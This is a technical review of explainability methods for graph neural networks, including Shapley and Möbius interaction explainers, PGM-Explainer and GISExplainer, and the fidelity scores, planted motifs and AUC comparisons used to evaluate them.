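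Zhang and colleagues compared six explainers on a measure that combines how the prediction changes when only the explanation is kept and when it is removed. GStarX came first on four of six datasets and had the highest average, 0.573, compared with 0.557 for SubgraphX and 0.511 for GraphSVX. It took 31 seconds per BBBP molecule, compared with 76 for SubgraphX and 3 for GraphSVX. On one mutagenic molecule, GStarX returned only the oxygen atoms of the NO₂ groups, which preserved the prediction better than the complete groups did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the oxygen atoms alone are enough for the network's prediction. But the test ran the network on isolated atoms, so the result may not apply to whole molecules.

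GStarX still returns one score per node, which doesn't show which nodes work together. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, combine interactions with graph structure in the Myerson–Taylor index. When a set of nodes is disconnected, the index evaluates each connected piece separately, so the network never processes a disconnected graph.

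This can give credit to nodes that the network ignores. Suppose a graph classifier outputs 1 if nodes x and z are both present and 0 otherwise, and the graph is a chain x–y–z. The Shapley values are 0.5 for x and z and 0 for y. The Myerson value, the single-node version of the index, treats x and z as separate until y connects them, so all three nodes seem necessary and each gets 1/3. Crediting y makes sense for a node prediction where messages have to travel through y, but it can be wrong for a graph prediction that pools all the nodes.

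### GraphSHAP-IQ and exact interactions

GraphSHAP-IQ, the method that Muschalik and colleagues introduced, uses the structure of the GNN to compute exact interactions of any order. Its players are nodes, with average features standing in for those of absent nodes. The method rests on Möbius interactions, which extend the pair formula to any set S:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

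The value m(S) is what the members of S contribute only as a complete group. Adding up m over all subsets of a graph gives back the network's output exactly. In the four-edge example, writing 1 for a kept edge and 0 for a dropped one, the score is

ab + c + d − cd

and the Möbius interactions are the coefficients: 1 for {a, b}, {c} and {d}, −1 for {c, d}, and 0 for everything else. The Shapley value splits each of these equally among its members, so c gets 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

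A graph with n nodes has 2ⁿ Möbius interactions, but in many GNNs most of them are zero. In a network with L layers, the final vector of a node v depends only on nodes within L edges of v, its receptive field. If a set S includes a node outside this field, the terms of m(S) form pairs that differ only in whether they include the outside node. The two outputs in each pair are equal, but one is added and the other subtracted, so they cancel and m(S) is 0 for v's vector.

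If the network adds up or averages the node vectors and then applies a linear output layer, the output is a weighted sum of the node vectors plus a constant. The output's interactions are then the same weighted sums of the nodes' interactions. A set that doesn't fit inside any single receptive field therefore has an interaction of exactly 0 in the output too. GraphSHAP-IQ uses this in four steps:

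1. Find the receptive field of every node and list all subsets of these fields.
2. Run the GNN once for each listed subset, with all other nodes masked.
3. Compute the Möbius interactions of the listed subsets.
4. Combine them into Shapley values, pair interactions or interactions of a higher order.

The number of runs is at most n · 2^r, where r is the size of the largest receptive field. A chain of 30 atoms needs only 432 runs for a two-layer network and 1,600 for a three-layer one. A star with one centre and 29 neighbours needs all 2³⁰ runs even with one layer, because the centre's receptive field is the whole graph.

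Muschalik and colleagues tested the method on eight datasets of molecules and proteins with GCNs, GATs and GINs. The table gives the approximate factor by which it reduced the number of runs on four of them:

| Dataset | Average nodes | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | 20.6 | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10² |
| Mutagenicity | 30.3 | 10⁵ | 10⁴ | 10² |
| PROTEINS | 39.1 | 10⁵ | 10³ | 10² |
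| COX2 | 41.2 | 10⁹ | 10⁸ | 10⁶ |

PROTEINS and COX2 have graphs of similar size, but those in PROTEINS are about four times as dense, so their receptive fields cover more of the graph. For one 30-atom Mutagenicity molecule, the method needed 7,693 runs instead of 1.07 billion. The interactions within the NO₂ groups contributed more to that prediction than the nitrogen atoms did on their own. In a molecule with a benzene ring, the largest positive Möbius interaction was among all six carbon atoms of the ring. A list of scores for single atoms or pairs cannot show this interaction directly.

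When receptive fields are too large for exact computation, GraphSHAP-IQ can approximate the results by limiting the size of the groups it considers. These approximations are more accurate than those of general sampling methods when small groups account for most of the interactions. Muschalik and colleagues also found that skipping interactions that must be zero improved every sampling method they tried except one based on random orders.

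The method's guarantee doesn't hold if the output layer is nonlinear. Muschalik and colleagues trained two GCNs on Mutagenicity, one with a linear output layer and one with a small neural network instead. Both models reached similar accuracy and relied on NO₂, but the second had interactions between atoms that shared no receptive field. They warn that many Shapley-based explainers, including SubgraphX and GStarX, implicitly assume that such interactions are negligible.

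For some tasks this assumption can't hold. In BA-MultiShapes, a graph is positive if it has exactly two of three patterns. With sum pooling and a linear output layer, each pattern adds a fixed amount to the score when the patterns are far apart. Adding a third pattern must turn a positive graph negative, so each pattern must lower the score. But then adding a second pattern could never turn a negative graph positive. A network that has learned this rule for distant patterns must therefore combine them in a nonlinear step after pooling, and GraphSHAP-IQ doesn't apply to such a network.

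### Replacing the sum with a Bayesian network

Vu and Thai (2020), in *PGM-Explainer*, object to all additive scores because GNNs combine their inputs nonlinearly, and a linear formula can't express that one node matters only when another has a certain state. They count GNNExplainer among the additive methods, which fairly describes its output, although its search adjusts the edge weights jointly.

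Their alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with arrows between them and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. For a graph prediction, PGM-Explainer builds one as follows:

1. Replace the features of randomly chosen nodes with the average over all nodes, run the GNN, and record which nodes changed and whether the prediction changed significantly. Repeat this hundreds of times.
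2. Test pairs of variables for statistical dependence, and keep those linked to the prediction.
3. Search for the Bayesian network that best fits the records, with a penalty for complexity.

For node predictions, the records also include changes in the predictions for neighbouring nodes. In one example, the probability that the resulting network assigns to node E's predicted role rises from 47.2 per cent with no information about the node's surroundings to 65.8 per cent given the state and prediction of node A.

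A conditional table can represent the four-edge example correctly. Suppose the prediction is positive when the score is at least 1.5, and altering a neighbour's features blocks its message. When both A neighbours are intact, the table shows that the prediction changes only if both C neighbours are altered. The single-variable tests can also detect the C neighbours, even though either can substitute for the other. If the method alters each neighbour half the time, the prediction changes in 87.5 per cent of samples where a given C neighbour is altered and 75 per cent of those where it is intact.

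The proofs for PGM-Explainer, however, assume that some Bayesian network has exactly the same independence relations as the data, which Vu and Thai call a perfect map. This assumption fails if, for example, the prediction changes when exactly one of two nodes is altered but not when both are. If each node is altered independently in half of the samples, the prediction changes half the time whether or not a given node is altered. The pairwise tests then find no dependence between either node and the prediction, so the method can discard both nodes.

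The tables also grow quickly. Ten yes/no variables that all affect the prediction need 1,024 rows, more than the 800 samples that Vu and Thai used in several experiments. For speed, they use hill climbing, which improves the network step by step and can stop before finding the best one.

Vu and Thai tested how many nodes in a planted pattern each method found. They designed the pattern in their Syn 6 dataset so that no single neighbour reveals a node's role. SHAP is an additive method based on Shapley values.

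| Method | Syn 1 | Syn 2 | Syn 6 | Bitcoin-Alpha, top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.947 | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.537 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.612 | 0.375 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.965 | 0.926 | 0.953 | 0.873 |

PGM-Explainer's lead over SHAP is small on Syn 1 and large on Syn 6, as expected if interactions explain it. GNNExplainer's results come from its default settings, and its original paper reported 0.925 on Syn 1. In the Bitcoin figures, an account counts as wrong if it gave the target no rating or a negative one, so the figures measure agreement with a human idea of what evidence is relevant. None of these tests checks whether the conditional probabilities are accurate.

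### Explainers built around edge interactions

More recent methods still output a subgraph but use interactions between edges to choose it. *GISExplainer* (Xian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) scores the interaction within a group of edges by comparing the group's Shapley value as a single player with the sum of its members' Shapley values, each computed with the other members absent. The importance of a subgraph is the sum of the absolute values of these scores over all groups of two or more edges in it. Starting at the target node, the method repeatedly adds the connected edge that raises this importance most.

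Xian and colleagues use absolute values because groups that lower the network's confidence also help to explain a prediction. But this discards the sign that separates synergy from redundancy. In the four-edge example, the explainer computes an interaction of +1 for {a, b} and −1 for {c, d}, but then gives both subgraphs an importance of 1.

Xian and colleagues tested the method on 20 nodes per dataset with a two-layer GCN. Fidelity here is the fall in the predicted probability, in percentage points, when the explanation is removed:

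| Dataset | GISExplainer: fidelity | GISExplainer: edges left out | Best competitor: fidelity | Best competitor: edges left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 84.8 | 86% | 82.7 (Gem) | 52% |
| BA-Community | 61.5 | 91% | 61.2 (PGExplainer) | 53% |
| Cora | 18.2 | 85% | 12.2 (PGM-Explainer) | 26% |
| PubMed | 19.6 | 81% | 10.5 (PGM-Explainer) | 49% |

On the synthetic datasets, GISExplainer reaches about the same fidelity with far fewer edges. On Cora and PubMed, two citation networks, it also has higher fidelity.

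Scoring candidates takes up to M · 2^Q steps for M edges and explanations of Q edges. In a timing test on five nodes per dataset, the average was 502 seconds on BA-Shapes and 6,420 seconds on PubMed. Without a shortcut that sets the interactions of disconnected groups to zero, the test took 4,349 seconds on BA-Shapes and ran out of memory on PubMed. Xian and colleagues also acknowledge that adding one edge at a time can end in a local optimum.

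*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces SeeExplainer, which avoids this computation by grouping edges before scoring them. Its motivating example is the nitro group, NO₂, whose bonds contribute more together than the sum of their separate effects. In a graph of n nodes, the method takes the √n nodes with the most edges as centres and assigns every other node to a nearby centre. It then splits each group, or "granular ball", in two if the halves' ratios of edges to nodes add up to more than the ratio of the whole. It deletes each ball, and each edge between balls, one at a time, and keeps those whose deletion lowers the output by more than the average effect of deleting a single edge.

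The splitting takes time proportional to (m + n) log n for m edges and n nodes, and scoring adds roughly one run of the GNN per edge. But the groups depend only on the graph's shape, so they needn't match what the network treats as a unit. For example, a ball that is a ring of six carbon atoms has six edges and six nodes, a ratio of 1. Splitting it into two chains of three atoms gives ratios of 2/3 each, which add up to 1.33, so the rule cuts the ring in half. Yet in the benzene molecule that Muschalik and colleagues analysed, the complete ring had the largest interaction. Like deleting single edges, deleting balls one at a time misses substitutes.

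Chen and colleagues report that SeeExplainer had the highest fidelity on all ten of their datasets, for both GINs and GCNs. They measure fidelity as the fall in output when the explanation is removed, minus the fall when only the explanation is kept. With a GIN, SeeExplainer scored 78.6 on Mutagenicity and 64.2 on MUTAG, while the best competitors scored 55.6 and 41.3. On MUTAG, the score dropped to 11.5 without the balls and 16.1 without the edges between them, so using both gives a much higher score than using either alone.

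Some of SeeExplainer's lead may come from having larger explanations, though. Chen and colleagues averaged fidelity over five explanation sizes, from 50 down to 10 per cent of the graph. SeeExplainer chooses its own size, and its score was almost identical at all five settings, which suggests that its explanations stayed the same while those of its competitors shrank.

### When one number per edge is enough

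Single scores have practical advantages over all these alternatives. A graph with 100 edges has 100 scores but 161,700 three-way interactions. A user can colour a molecule's edges by score and read the result at a glance, while a drawing of thousands of interactions would be unreadable.

Scoring edges one at a time can also take very little computation. GOAt (Lu, Mills and colleagues, 2024) needs neither sampling nor training. It expands the GNN's output into a sum of products and splits each product equally among its variables. If one term is 10 times the product of three edges, each edge gets 10/3. The scores add up to the difference between the output with and without the input features. Deleting any one of the three edges would remove all 10 points, so the equal split, like Shapley values, hides how the edges depend on each other. For ReLU units, GOAt also divides the credit equally among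 all inputs that can affect a unit, which Lu and colleagues describe as an approximation.

Scoring nodes or edges one at a time loses little when the interactions between them are small. Muschalik and colleagues explained a GNN that predicts how chlorine spreads through a water network, and found that the effects that mattered were mostly those of single nodes. On Syn 1, additive SHAP found almost as many of the right nodes as PGM-Explainer did.

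A model can also be built so that its contributions do add up. *Graph Additive Models Disentangling Feature, Topology, and Interactions* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) presents AMIGA, whose output is exactly a constant plus the contributions of each node. Each node has one contribution from its features, one from the small patterns it belongs to, and one from the interaction of the two. AMIGA did better than an earlier additive model on eight of ten benchmarks, but ordinary GNNs were more accurate on most of the real-world ones. Even in AMIGA, a node's contribution isn't the effect of deleting it, because deletion also changes the patterns around its neighbours.

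For an ordinary GNN, a user can combine one score per edge with a few pairwise interactions. Shapley values are a better starting point than single deletions, because they give credit to substitutes such as c and d. The ten highest-scoring edges form 45 pairs, so deleting each edge and each pair takes 55 runs. If deleting both edges in a pair lowers the output by less than the sum of the separate falls, the edges work together, and if it lowers the output by more, they can replace each other. For a and b, the joint fall is 1 and the separate falls add up to 2, so these edges work together.

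## Checking an explanation with fidelity scores and planted motifs

Researchers check explanations in two main ways. They can compute a fidelity score, which measures how much the network's output changes when the explanation is removed from the graph or is the only part kept. They can also compare the explanation with a planted motif, a small pattern that is inserted into synthetic graphs and determines the label. Computing a fidelity score requires altering the graph, so it relies on the same kinds of assumptions that explainers make. Comparing an explanation with a planted motif avoids those assumptions, but the comparison doesn't use the trained network.

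### The main scores and what they change

Write p(G) for the probability that the network gives its original prediction on graph G, and R for the explanation subgraph. The two basic scores are averages over many graphs:

Fid+ = average of [ p(G) − p(G without R) ]

Fid− = average of [ p(G) − p(R alone) ]

A high Fid+ indicates that the explanation is necessary, and a low Fid− indicates that it is sufficient. Some papers use the true label instead of the predicted one, or count changes of label instead of changes in probability. *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) combines the two scores by taking the harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid−, which is low if either value is low. For example, if Fid+ is 0.8 and 1 − Fid− is 0.1, the combined score is 0.18.

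Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, introduced randomised versions:

RFid+ = average of [ p(G) − p(G without a random part of R) ]

RFid− = average of [ p(G) − p(R plus a random part of the rest) ]

RFid+ deletes each edge of the explanation with probability α₁, and RFid− keeps each edge outside it with probability α₂. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, these scores equal Fid+ and Fid−. Zheng and colleagues set α₁ to 0.1 and α₂ to 0.9, so each draw deletes only about a tenth of the explanation's edges for RFid+, or a tenth of the edges outside it for RFid−.

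Azzolin and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on faithfulness, fit all these scores into one template:

Suf(R) = E[ d(G, G′) ], where G′ keeps R and changes the rest

Nec(R) = E[ d(G, G′) ], where G′ changes R and keeps the rest

Here d is the difference between the network's outputs on the two graphs, and E is the average over the allowed changes. They rescale the results to exp(−Suf) and 1 − exp(−Nec), so that higher is better for both. The scores differ mainly in which changes they allow:

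| Score | Property tested | Change to the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Fid− | sufficiency | deletes all edges and zeroes all features outside R |
| RFid− | sufficiency | deletes random edges outside R |
| PS | sufficiency | multiplies everything outside R by its relevance score |
| Unf | sufficiency | zeroes all features outside R |
| Suf, as tested in 2025 | sufficiency | deletes random edges outside R, or also swaps in the rest of another graph |
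| Fid+ | necessity | deletes all edges and zeroes all features in R |
| RFid+ | necessity | deletes random edges in R |
| PN | necessity | multiplies everything in R by its relevance score |
| Nec, as tested in 2025 | necessity | deletes a fixed number of edges from R |

PS stands for probability of sufficiency and PN for probability of necessity. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) defines PS more simply as the share of graphs where the explanation alone gives the original prediction, and PN as the share where removing the explanation changes the prediction.

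In the four-edge example, with the model's score in place of a probability, the results are:

| Explanation | Fid+ | Fid− | RFid+ | RFid− | Nec, one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.67 |
| {a, b} | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 1 |
| {c} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| {a, b, c, d} | 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 |

The full graph gets the best possible Fid+ and Fid−, so these scores mean little unless the compared explanations are similar in size. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their randomised versions don't solve this. The table also shows that randomising can hide an omission. The set {a, b} leaves out both C edges and loses a point, which Fid− reflects. The loss barely affects RFid−, because a random draw omits both c and d only 1 per cent of the time.

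### When the score shares the explainer's assumption

A wrong explanation can get a high fidelity score if the explainer and the score rest on the same assumption. One example is the network that flags an account as spam because the account is zero years old. An explainer that removes features by setting them to zero will leave the age out of its explanation. Unf also sets the omitted features to zero, so the prediction doesn't change and the explanation gets a perfect score.

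Fractional edges cause the same problem. In the modified four-edge model with introduced evidence, a soft mask with a weight of 0.5 on c and 0 elsewhere scored 2.5, although the full graph scores 2. Fid− is therefore −0.5 on this mask, which appears better than the perfect score of 0. On the rounded subgraph {c}, Fid− is 1.

An explainer that deletes one edge at a time returns {a, b}. A check that deletes c and d one at a time will give the same result, but Fid− reveals the missing point because it deletes both at once.

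The way the evaluator removes edges also affects which explanations score best. Di Mauro and colleagues found that edge rankings usually did best under the kind of removal that had produced them. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) compared explainers on six datasets, once deleting edges and once setting their weights to zero. The top three explainers were the same under both methods only on Benzene.

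### Scores that ignore irrelevant edges

Azzolin and colleagues prove that Fid+, PN and RFid+ don't depend on how many irrelevant edges an explanation contains. Their example is a chain of nodes in which a one-layer GNN makes a prediction about the first node. Only the edge from the second node matters, because one layer passes messages only between neighbors. An explanation with just this edge and one with 100 edges, including this one, get the same Fid+, because removing either explanation cuts off the first node. They also get the same RFid+, because its random deletions remove the relevant edge with the same probability in both cases.

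Nec avoids this by deleting a fixed number of edges from the explanation. If it deletes one, it always removes the relevant edge from the one-edge explanation, but does so only 10 per cent of the time in an explanation with ten edges. The number must not grow with the explanation, or this difference disappears. It also shouldn't depend on the size of the individual graph. Suppose an explanation has two edges, one of them relevant, and the number deleted is 10 per cent of the graph's edges. In a graph of ten edges, Nec deletes one edge, which is the relevant one half the time. In a graph of 20 edges, it deletes both, so it always removes the relevant one. Azzolin and colleagues therefore set the number as a share of the average graph size in the dataset.

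They tested this on explanations that GSAT, a self-explaining network, produced for the synthetic dataset Motif2. As the explanations grew from the top 30 to the top 90 per cent of edges, Nec penalised the increase in size, falling from 54 to 34, whereas RFid+ rose slightly, from 18 to 21.

Nec has its own weakness with substitutes. With a budget of one deletion, {c, d} gets a Nec of 0, although deleting both edges lowers the score by one point. In the table above, {a, b} has a higher Nec than {a, b, c}, even though only {a, b, c} preserves the full score. A low Nec can therefore mean that the explanation contains either irrelevant edges or substitutes.

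Azzolin and colleagues also prove that, for some networks and graphs, choosing a different set of allowed changes can shift Suf or Nec across its whole range. In an experiment on Motif2 with three self-explaining networks, LECI scored higher than GSAT on Suf (81 against 78) when the changes included swapping in parts of other graphs, but GSAT scored higher (84 against 82) when only deletions were allowed. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, so the experiment is weak evidence that rankings change. Still, the theorem implies that a Suf or Nec value can't be interpreted unless the paper reporting it states the allowed changes.

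### Explanations unrelated to the prediction

A stricter test of a score is whether it rejects explanations that are certainly wrong. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on self-explaining GNNs, in which an extractor selects a subgraph and a classifier predicts from it.

In the synthetic dataset RBGV, the label depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node. An extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the green node for one label and the violet node for the other. The classifier then gets every label right, but the explanation shows a node that can't be the reason for the label, because every graph contains it. The selected node is a code for the label, like the carbon–carbon bond that marked mutagenic molecules.

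Azzolin and colleagues manipulated networks to produce such explanations, usually with little loss of accuracy. For each explanation, they then tried up to 50 of the changes each score allows. An explanation failed a sufficiency score if any change outside it altered the label, and failed a necessity score if any change inside it left the label the same.

Ideally, a score would reject all of these explanations. On MUTAG, Fid+ rejected only 4 to 5 per cent. On RBGV, Suf and RFid− rejected almost none. Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which looks for the largest change in output over all graphs between the explanation and the full graph:

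EST(R) = max d(G, G′), over all G′ that contain R and are contained in G

EST tests the main condition for a prime implicant, which is that the prediction stays the same however much of the rest of the graph is added back. It rejected 94 to 97 per cent of the explanations on MUTAG but only about half on RBGV. More samples raised its rejection rate on RBGV to about 65 per cent, while the other scores either didn't improve or levelled off at about 17 per cent.

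An insufficient explanation can pass EST, because 50 samples cover very few of the ways to add edges back. EST can also reject a good explanation because a partial graph is unlike the graphs the network was trained on. Azzolin and colleagues accept these false rejections to miss fewer bad explanations. EST never rejects the full graph, and GSAT returned the full graph on SST2P, a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment.

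Such explanations also arise in ordinary training. The table shows four networks that Azzolin and colleagues trained normally, with settings that favour small explanations. The MNISTsp dataset represents handwritten digits as graphs.

| Dataset and network | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid− | Rejected by RFid− | Explanations highlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV, SMGNN | 87% | 54% | 78% | green and violet nodes |
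| MNISTsp, SMGNN | 99.5% | 69% | 96% | background pixels |
| SST2P, DIR | 50% | 38% | 14% | punctuation and common words |
| MNISTsp, GSAT | 2% | 1% | 5% | the digit |

The rejection rates don't apply to post-hoc explainers, which explain a network that never learned such a code. Suppose an explainer returned the green node for an ordinary network that counts red and blue nodes. Deleting the green node would leave the output unchanged, so Fid+ would expose the error. In a self-explaining network, the classifier does react to the green node, so necessity scores can miss the error.

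Scores that rely on particular changes to the graph have the same limits for ordinary networks as for self-explaining ones. A score that only deletes edges can't detect either kind of network's reliance on node features. Fid− can also give a good score to the green node as an explanation of the ordinary network. The green node alone is a graph with no red or blue nodes, so if the network labels ties as "not more blue", every graph with that label keeps it when reduced to the green node. EST works unchanged on post-hoc explanations, since it only requires running the network on partial graphs.

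### Correcting for distribution shift

Fidelity scores also don't show whether the output changed because the network lost its evidence or because the altered graph is unlike the graphs it was trained on. Amara and colleagues found clear signs of the second cause when they measured how closely the network's prediction on the explanation alone matched its original prediction. On BA-2Motifs, random edges scored higher than any explainer or the planted motif itself. On MNISTbin, another digit dataset, the inverse of the reference explanation, which marks every edge except the correct ones, scored highest. In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021) ran tests on nine real-world datasets and found that random edges were about as faithful as the output of leading explainers, and sometimes more so.

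Robust Fidelity, the method behind RFid+ and RFid−, reduces the shift by deleting fewer edges at once. It assumes that the network is still reliable on slightly altered graphs. To test it, Zheng and colleagues took planted motifs, removed some of their edges and added some irrelevant ones. They then checked whether each score ranked the damaged explanations by their distance from the motif. The ideal correlation is −1 for Fid+ and RFid+, and 1 for Fid− and RFid−:

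| Dataset and network | Fid+ | RFid+ | Fid− | RFid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles, GCN | 0.23 | −0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| MUTAG, GCN | −0.19 | −1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.92 | −1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Tree-Grid, GIN | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |

The randomised scores do much better in the first two rows. In the last row, every score ranks the explanations backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the GIN generalises poorly on this task. Alternatively, the GIN may not use the planted motif, in which case the motif is the wrong standard. The test also can't show that RFid+ ignores irrelevant edges, because each correlation compares only explanations with the same proportion of added edges.

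GInX-Eval, the method that Amara and colleagues introduced, retrains the network instead. It removes the top-ranked edges from all training and test graphs, fine-tunes the network on the reduced training graphs and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs:

GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after removing the top fraction t of edges

EdgeRank = Σ (1 − t) · [ GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t) ], for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

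EdgeRank is higher when the edges an explainer ranks first matter most. A 0.3 fall in accuracy gives an EdgeRank of 0.3 if it all happens in the first step, but only 0.06 if it all happens in the last.

With fine-tuning, accuracy on a synthetic dataset with house and grid motifs fell sharply once 10 per cent of the edges had been removed if the planted edges were removed first, and it didn't fall if they were removed last. Without fine-tuning, it fell in both cases. Amara and colleagues also conclude that several explainers, including Integrated Gradients and PGExplainer, do no better than random. But except on Benzene, removing random edges lowered accuracy about as much as removing the reference edges, so we can infer little about an explainer that does no better than random on those datasets.

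GInX-Eval measures how much information the removed edges contain that the rest of the graph lacks, which may differ from what the original network used. If one of two equally informative edges is removed, the fine-tuned network can switch to the other. The removal can also reveal the label. If an explainer removes an NO₂ group from every mutagenic molecule, the network may learn to recognise the gap, so accuracy stays high and a correct explanation looks uninformative. Fine-tuning also takes a lot of computation, so Amara and colleagues recommend GInX-Eval for validating other scores rather than for routine use.

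*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) addresses the leak by fine-tuning the network on random deletions that don't depend on any explainer, so the same fine-tuned network can be used for all explainers. It computes RFid+ and RFid− on this network, but never deletes more than a share β of the input, the largest share deleted during fine-tuning. For example, if an explanation contains 60 of a graph's 100 edges, an RFid+ that deletes half of the explanation removes 30 edges, while F-Fidelity with β = 0.1 removes ten.

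Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity on images, time series and text, but not on graphs. They added increasing amounts of noise to an explanation, so the correct ranking was known in advance, and checked whether each score recovered it. In the hardest case, GradCAM explanations of CIFAR-100 images, the correlation for deleting important parts should be −1. It was −0.60 for F-Fidelity, 0.20 for Robust Fidelity, 0.81 for ordinary fidelity and 0.99 for retraining on each explainer's deletions. In several other cases, Robust Fidelity did as well as F-Fidelity.

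F-Fidelity can also provably reveal the right size for an explanation. Its version of Fid+ rises until the explanation contains all the most influential elements, and falls once the explanation is large enough. The proof assumes that elements with the same level of influence are interchangeable. This assumption fails in the four-edge example, where all four edges have the same Shapley value but {a, b, c} scores 2 and {a, c, d} only 1.

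F-Fidelity evaluates explanations of a network by running a fine-tuned copy of it, so it assumes that fine-tuning hasn't changed which evidence the network uses. This assumption can fail even if accuracy stays the same, because training on graphs with missing edges can lead a network to spread its reliance across several interchangeable pieces of evidence.

### What planted motifs can verify

Researchers can check an explanation against a planted motif without deleting anything from the graph. Ying and colleagues built BA-Shapes by attaching 80 five-node houses (each a square with a triangular roof) to a random graph of 300 nodes and adding some random edges. The task is to predict whether a node is at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside all houses. The house is the reference explanation. In BA-2Motifs, Luo and colleagues gave each graph either a house or a ring and used the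 motif as its label. In MUTAG, a dataset of real molecules, they treated the NO₂ and NH₂ groups as the motifs of mutagenic molecules.

The reference explanation comes from how someone built or annotated the data. For example, the generator in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) marks as correct every part of a planted motif within L edges of the target node, where L is the number of layers in the trained network. It uses no other information about the network.

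A network can predict the labels without using the whole motif. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) examined a three-layer GCN on BA-Shapes. For nodes in the middle of a house, the complete house almost always gave the right prediction, but so did the triangle or the square alone, with similar certainty. An explainer that returns the triangle is scored as finding only three of the house's six edges, even though the triangle is a smaller sufficient explanation. Himmelhuber and colleagues suggest testing several candidate patterns on the trained network and using the best one as the reference.

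BA-2Motifs makes shortcuts even easier. Its two motifs are a ring of five nodes and a house, which is the same ring with one extra edge across it. *L2XGNN* (2022) describes a network trained on this dataset that relied mostly on the ring and had poor test accuracy. High accuracy doesn't rule out the problem. Wang and Shen studied a network that was 99.6 per cent accurate on another synthetic dataset but was highly likely to assign eight incorrect patterns to the class of a motif called House-X, because the patterns shared one feature with that motif.

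The same uncertainty applies to real molecules. Luo and colleagues report that PGExplainer finds the NO₂ group, while GNNExplainer returned carbon rings and part of an NO₂ group for one molecule. If the network had used the rings, GNNExplainer's answer would have been more accurate.

A mismatch between an explanation and the planted motif can mean that the explainer failed or that the network learned something else. A match can also mislead, as when Azzolin, Teso and colleagues built self-explaining networks whose explanations closely matched the human reference although the predictions also relied on attributes outside it. Planted motifs work best when independent tests have shown that the network depends on the motif, for example by altering the motif in whole graphs and checking that the prediction changes.

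### One explainer, several AUCs

Most comparisons with a motif use the AUC, which can be high even when the explanation is wrong. Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges, six of them in the motif, and an explainer ranks 20 wrong edges above all six. The AUC is 0.98, but none of the top six edges is correct.

Himmelhuber and colleagues found such a gap for GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes. For nodes at the top of a house, the AUC was 0.98, but the area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to mistakes among the highest-ranked edges, was 0.69. For nodes in the middle, the figures were 0.98 and 0.51. The researchers also ran the network on the final subgraphs, which isn't part of calculating an AUC. The predicted label changed for 19 per cent of GNNExplainer's explanations, 18 per cent of PGExplainer's and 39 per cent of CF-GNNExplainer's.

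AUCs for the same explainer and dataset also differ between papers:

| Explainer and dataset | AUC in one paper | AUC in another |
|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer, Tree-Grid | 0.68 (Huang and colleagues) | 0.67 (Li and colleagues) |
| PGExplainer, BA-2Motifs | 0.73 (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) | 0.68 (Zhang, Luo and Wei) |
| PGExplainer, Mutagenicity with a GIN | 0.86 (Luo, Yin and colleagues) | 0.63 (Guerra and colleagues) |
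| ProxyExplainer, Benzene | 0.85 with a GCN (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) | 0.65 with a GIN (Luo, Yin and colleagues) |

The first two rows agree fairly well. Both papers used a GIN, yet the gap in the third row is 0.23, which is larger than many of the improvements that papers report for new methods. However, Guerra and colleagues had modified their GIN to accept edge weights, and two networks with the same design can learn to use different evidence.

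The ranking of explainers can also reverse between studies. Luo and colleagues reported that PGExplainer beat GNNExplainer by relatively large margins. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) retested several explainers on BA-Shapes and BA-Community. GNNExplainer came first on BA-Community. PGExplainer did worse than in its original paper, as a separate reproducibility study had also found.

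Even a dataset's name can be ambiguous. Ying and colleagues used a version of MUTAG with 4,337 molecules, while Weinbauer and colleagues looked for molecules contained in one another in a version with fewer than 200. The safest comparison is between explainers that one paper ran on the same trained network, with the same reference edges.

### Judging explanations by how well they generalise

Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a score that needs neither deletions nor a reference explanation. They assume that a good explanation identifies the part of the graph that causes the label, and that this part stays predictive when other properties of the data change. They therefore use an explainer's output to guide the training of a new GNN and check whether it does better on unfamiliar graphs:

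EGS = 100% × (accuracy with guidance − accuracy without) / accuracy without

EGS stands for Explanation-Generalization Score. Zhang and colleagues extract the most common connected pattern from an explainer's outputs and mark every node that belongs to a copy of it. The new GNN is trained on whole graphs, but training penalizes it when its predictions are sensitive to unmarked nodes. The unfamiliar graphs differ from the training graphs in one property, such as molecular weight.

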